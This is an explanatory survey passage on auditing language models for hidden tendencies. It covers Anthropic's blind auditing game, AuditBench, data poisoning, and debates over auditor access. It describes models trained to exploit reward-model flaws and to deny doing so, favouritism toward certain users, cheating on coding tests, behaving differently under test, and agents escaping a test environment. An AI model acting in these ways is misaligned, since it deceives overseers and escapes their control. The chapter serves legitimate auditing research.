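Most auditors of commercial models therefore have to use a stand-in for the training data, as Hansen and colleagues did with RedPajama. A safer approach is to test the suspected cause on an open model first. If removing certain text from OLMo's training data reduces a bias, the same kind of text is a plausible cause of a similar bias in GPT or Claude, but confirming this would require their developers' data.

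## Concealed tendencies: what auditors found with and without the training data

Most of the audits so far began with a suspicion, such as that a model recommends opioids more often to one group. Output audits are good at confirming or rejecting such suspicions. Discovering a tendency nobody suspected is harder, because the auditor doesn't know which question to ask or what a revealing answer would look like. It is harder still if training has taught the model to deny the tendency.

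### How many prompts a rare behaviour can escape

If a behaviour appears on a fraction f of the prompts people send to a model, the chance that it appears on none of n randomly chosen prompts is (1 − f)ⁿ.

| How often the behaviour appears | Missed by 100 prompts | Missed by 1,000 prompts | Missed by 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
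| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An auditor who never sees a behaviour in n prompts can still calculate an upper bound on f, the fraction of such prompts that produce it. Setting (1 − f)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for f gives about 3/n. If the behaviour never appears in 2,000 prompts, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it occurs on fewer than about 0.15% of such prompts. If people ask the model a million such questions a day, that bound still allows about 1,500 bad answers a day.

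The ceiling holds only if the prompts are a random sample of real use and the auditor recognises the behaviour every time it occurs. If the auditor flags only one in five occurrences, the ceiling rises to 0.75%.

An auditor who suspects the right trigger needs far fewer prompts to find a concealed tendency. If a model gives flattering answers half the time to users who mention a certain employer, and one user in 10,000 mentions it, the behaviour appears on one prompt in 20,000. An auditor would then need about 60,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. An auditor who suspected the employer would have a 97% chance with five prompts that mentioned it.

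### A blind auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to find it. The objective concerned reward models, which imitate human raters by scoring a language model's answers during fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues invented 52 flaws that reward models might have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They used a language model to write blog posts, paper abstracts and company memos that described these flaws as real. Many of these documents cited an imaginary Oxford study. Marks and colleagues then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku further on the documents.

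At this point the model had learned about the flaws but did not exploit them noticeably more than before. The researchers next trained it to exploit 47 of the 52 flaws. It also began to exploit the other five, which no training example had rewarded, and new flaws first described to it in a prompt. This is good evidence that the model had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, rather than 47 separate habits.

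The model sometimes admitted this aim when asked about its behaviour, so the researchers trained it not to. One of the 47 flaws was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers in which a model admits that errors in reward models affect it. The training also included many attempts to get the model to reveal its aim.

The teams knew nothing about the flaws. They had to explain one odd behaviour, a habit of ending poems with a stanza about the poem itself, and list other behaviours with the same cause. To succeed, a team had to name the reward model flaws as the cause and list more than 90% of them. Three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data. The researchers asked one of them, Team 3, not to use sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Team 4 could only question the model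 through an API.

| Team | Access | Hours of work until the discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | API only | Not found in more than 14 | More than 70 |

Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours, or at most seven of the 52, and never found their common cause.

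### How the data led to the answer

The training sample contained 4.5 million passages, and only about one document in 10,000 discussed the flaws. A team that read documents at random would have needed about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding one that did. The successful teams needed a clue about what to look for.

Team 3 got its clue by writing the beginning of the model's reply, as if the model were making private notes about what not to mention, and letting the model continue. Several hundred continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team planned to search the training data for these terms, which would have directly revealed the documents, but it found them slightly sooner by searching for an invented person's name from one of the fine-tuning examples. This worked only because the model that wrote the documents kept reusing the same names.

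Team 1's only active researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI assistant with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which internal features became active. One of them was most active on training documents about the flaws. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search program could have found such a document without using the audited model. When they searched the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence, one of the documents ranked 20th.

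The internal features were more useful than search when auditors started from an example of the behaviour. Searching with a recipe that included unwanted chocolate mostly returned other recipes, but the features active while the model wrote such a recipe included one for reward model flaws.

Team 4 could have solved the game by asking the model one question about the Oxford study. The researchers had checked beforehand that the model would describe the study and list all 52 flaws if asked about it directly, but Team 4 never learned that the study existed. The team noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy, or eagerness to please, at 8.5 out of 10, but there were too many possible explanations. For example, it could not rule out that the developer had trained the model to show each odd behaviour separately. The other teams could check the fine-tuning examples and see that some of the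 behaviours never appeared there.

How often the model revealed its secret depended heavily on the technique. With Team 3's opening, 11% of continuations mentioned reward models or the type of training that uses them, so 26 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one mention. In simulated conversations, the model revealed the flaws in 1.2% of cases when it wrote the user's lines and 0.2% when it wrote its own. At 0.2%, an auditor would need about 1,500 attempts for the same 95% chance. Team 3 also let the model write freely from an empty prompt, which produced a few brief mentions of the flaws, but nobody on the team noticed them.

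### Testing one flaw with a rate

One of the invented flaws was that reward models penalise answers that tell users to see a doctor. An auditor who suspected this could test it with the methods of the earlier sections. Suppose the auditor sends the same 100 medical questions to the altered model and the original Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the altered model recommends seeing a doctor in 50% of its answers, compared with 80% for the original. Even if the auditor ignores that both models answered the same questions, the standard error of the 30-point gap is 6.4 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

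This test needs a baseline from outside the altered model. Counterfactual pairs would probably show no difference, because a model that avoids recommending doctors, whoever the user is, treats men and women, or Black and White patients, alike. The original model is the most convenient baseline, but clinicians' judgements of which users needed a doctor would also show which omissions were dangerous.

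An auditor who confirmed the flaw would still be far from explaining it. Avoiding doctors has no obvious connection with putting chocolate in recipes or breaking a naming convention in code, so an auditor who found all three might reasonably treat them as unrelated. A developer who then fixed them one by one would leave the underlying aim in place.

### Reasons for caution about the comparison

Anthropic, which ran the game, says in its summary, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), that access to the training data "proved crucial", but advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. There were only four teams, and they differed in size and experience. Team 4 came from outside the company. It also lacked the weights and the outline of the model's training that the other teams had. Team 3 offers the most useful comparison because in practice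 it only questioned the model and searched the data. Its success suggests that the data mattered more than the weights, although one team is a very small sample.

The training data was probably more useful in the game than it would be in a real audit. The sample contained documents, next to one another, that stated the cause of the behaviour in plain words. Few real biases are likely to be explained so plainly in the training data, and they are hard to trace to their source by searching or counting words, as the section on training text showed.

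The concealment was artificial too, and it was imperfect. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic researchers later repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. After concealment training, the model almost never revealed the secret when made to write the user's lines or complete a description of itself. One sparse autoencoder feature still became active when the model exploited a flaw, even though the autoencoder had never been trained on the documents about the flaws. The feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who did not know the secret might have ignored it.

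Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a newer tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences, and reports a test of it on a Claude 3.5 Haiku model from the same game. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, AI agents with this tool found the model's secret in 12% of runs without the training data, while agents that could only chat with the model or use sparse autoencoders almost never did. An auditor could repeat the investigation many times, but would have to recognise the right explanation among many wrong ones.

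### AuditBench and the value of reading internals

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which let them repeat the investigation thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents that described it and half from conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods.

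The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in every set-up and had one extra tool in most of them. It investigated each model 16 times per set-up, and an investigation succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour. This standard is generous because a real auditor with ten suspicions would still have to find out which was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
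|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
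| Adjusting internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. Tools that read or altered internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, those that had learned from documents and received the weaker concealment training. On models with the stronger concealment training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

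Internal features helped the agent discover some behaviours. With chat alone, it discovered one model's hostility to AI regulation in one of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoders raised this to eight, because features related to government and regulation led the agent to ask about policy. But using the helper's prompts and writing the start of the model's replies raised the number to 15.

Some models gave only positive feedback to users who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Random questions would almost never reveal this, and none of the tools that used the models' internal activity helped. Having the models write the user's side of a conversation, a black-box technique, did help, because they often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the models treated staff from different companies, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs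 on the models with the weaker concealment training.

The internal tools did poorly partly because the agent used them badly. In one case, features about programming competitions were a clue that the model cheated on coding tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A skilled person might have done better. The agent also used black-box tools poorly, never trying plain text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

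None of the set-ups included the training data, so AuditBench doesn't show whether access to it would have helped more than any of these tools. The results suggest that Marks and colleagues' model was an easier target than many others, because it too had learned about its behaviour from documents. For models that had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger concealment training, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. All the behaviours came from deliberate, narrow training, which Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge may leave clearer traces than a tendency that developed gradually.

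The best black-box techniques also require the auditor to write part of the model's reply or send text outside the usual conversation format, and a commercial API may not allow either.

### Medical misinformation that standard tests miss

A harmful tendency can go unnoticed even if nobody trains the model to hide it. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, models trained on text with a small amount of medical misinformation did about as well on standard medical benchmarks as unaltered models, but were more likely to give harmful answers.

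A benchmark is a fixed set of exam questions, and few of them may touch on the false claims. Even if the model got those few wrong, its average over thousands of questions would barely change. An auditor who suspected a particular false claim could ask about it in many ways and compare the answers with medical guidelines. Without a suspicion, the auditor would have to check advice across all of medicine or search the training text for statements that contradict reliable sources.

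### Associations that do not reach the answers

A model can also hold an association that its answers do not reveal. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such an association in three small open-weight models. They recorded each model's internal activity on two sets of sentences, one in which a user claims long experience of a subject and one in which the user claims to be a beginner. The difference between the average activity on each set gave them a direction that represents expertise. The further the activity on a new prompt lies in that direction, the more strongly the model appears to represent the user as an expert.

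The researchers then asked questions about 20 occupations and added a phrase such as "I'm a woman" or "I'm Hispanic". The expertise score varied with gender and race, while the reading level of the answers mostly did not. Income affected both. Stating a relevant occupation reduced most differences. Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users, so the differences did not follow a simple stereotype.

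In a second task, the models decided whether to hire applicants for an IT job. Hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups, although the expertise scores did. Artificially increasing the expertise signal in Gemma-2-2B raised its hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and reducing it lowered the rate to 24.8%, so the signal can affect decisions.

Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of behaviour underestimate the demographic associations in these models. That is plausible, but the associations may do no harm if they are too weak to change an answer. The researchers shifted the signal on purpose, which does not show that the smaller natural differences between groups would change any hiring decision. Their measures of behaviour were also crude. Reading level is a poor measure of the quality of advice, and Llama-3-8B hired 95.3% of applicants, which left little room for a gap between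 groups. The same model often gave higher expertise scores to the applicants it rejected, so the score is a doubtful measure of whom it prefers.

The result is most useful as a warning about untested prompts. Karvonen and Marks found almost no racial gap in hiring until they added company details to the prompts. An association inside the model could explain how such a gap appears, and an auditor who knew about the association could look for prompts where it affects the output.

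### How much access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor with only black-box access must guess which inputs matter, because a model accepts far more inputs than anyone could test. Queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out without further assumptions. A developer who knows the auditor's questions can also train the model to answer them acceptably without fixing the underlying problem.

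An auditor with the weights can also calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a bad answer, which is usually faster than guessing. Another method is to fine-tune the model and see whether a harmful ability suppressed by safety training returns. Casper and colleagues also consider an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Sample answers could only provide examples, but if no program could tell from the model's internal activity whether the user was conservative or liberal, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the model treats both alike.

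Few capable models are likely to pass that test, because they pick up most of what users say about themselves. If a model represents the user's politics, the auditor still needs an output audit to find out whether this changes its answers.

Casper and colleagues' case for giving auditors training data and development records is more directly relevant to discovery. For example, if an auditor learns that the people who rated answers came from a narrow group, that suggests particular biases, which an output audit can then test for. To protect trade secrets, they propose letting auditors run their analyses remotely without copying the weights, or work in secure rooms at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites.

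Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors need at least black-box access, and that training data alone cannot show how a model behaves because the same data can produce different models. An auditor therefore has to test the finished model. Such a test also exposes few trade secrets, and the auditor can reuse it when the developer changes the design.

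They compare an audit to a legal case in which the null hypothesis serves as the legal presumption. The choice of presumption can decide the verdict. In the worked audit, the data on the second model could neither establish a gap nor rule out a large one. The auditor would therefore have failed if the law presumed the model fair, and the developer would have failed if the law required it to show that any gap was below 5 points.

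Black-box results can differ from a model's behaviour in practice, because a model can detect a test and behave differently, and a provider can send an auditor's questions to a different model. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they write that the results are guaranteed to match. But they agree with Casper and colleagues that black-box access is sometimes insufficient, for example when a court needs to know what the developers intended. The two groups disagree mostly about which access an auditor should receive first and how much further access is justified.

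In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured part of that trade-off. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the number of queries, the size of the auditing network and how much of the audited model's internal activity it had access to. In their paper, "data" means answers to the auditor's queries, not the text the audited model was trained on.

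More queries and a larger auditing network helped most in estimating the gap between two groups. Larger sets of queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was fairly large, while using internal activity reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising because the gap is defined as a difference between average outputs. The audited models were simple classifiers with five inputs, so the exact figures are weak evidence about language models.

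Access to the model's internal activity mattered much more for detecting a developer who secretly returned the model's answer to a different input. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however many queries they made.

The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Without access to the models' internal activity, an auditor with 3,000 example conversations reached an average AUC of 0.90. With activity from a single layer, the average was 0.92 with 100 examples and 0.98 with 3,000. Auditors who could read internal activity still had to know what kind of lie they were looking for. The detectors had learned from one kind, in which the model's instructions told it to deceive. On other kinds, the average AUC of auditors with the most access and examples fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind it was close to chance.

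Auditors rarely get to choose how much access they have. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that developers decide what access outsiders get to the most advanced systems, and that this is often only an API. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) links the demand for black-box methods to competition, which has made companies more secretive about their data and designs.

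Auditors can also get greater access in other ways without being allowed to query the model. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined seven questions agreed in advance, but the researchers were not allowed to query the main model involved.
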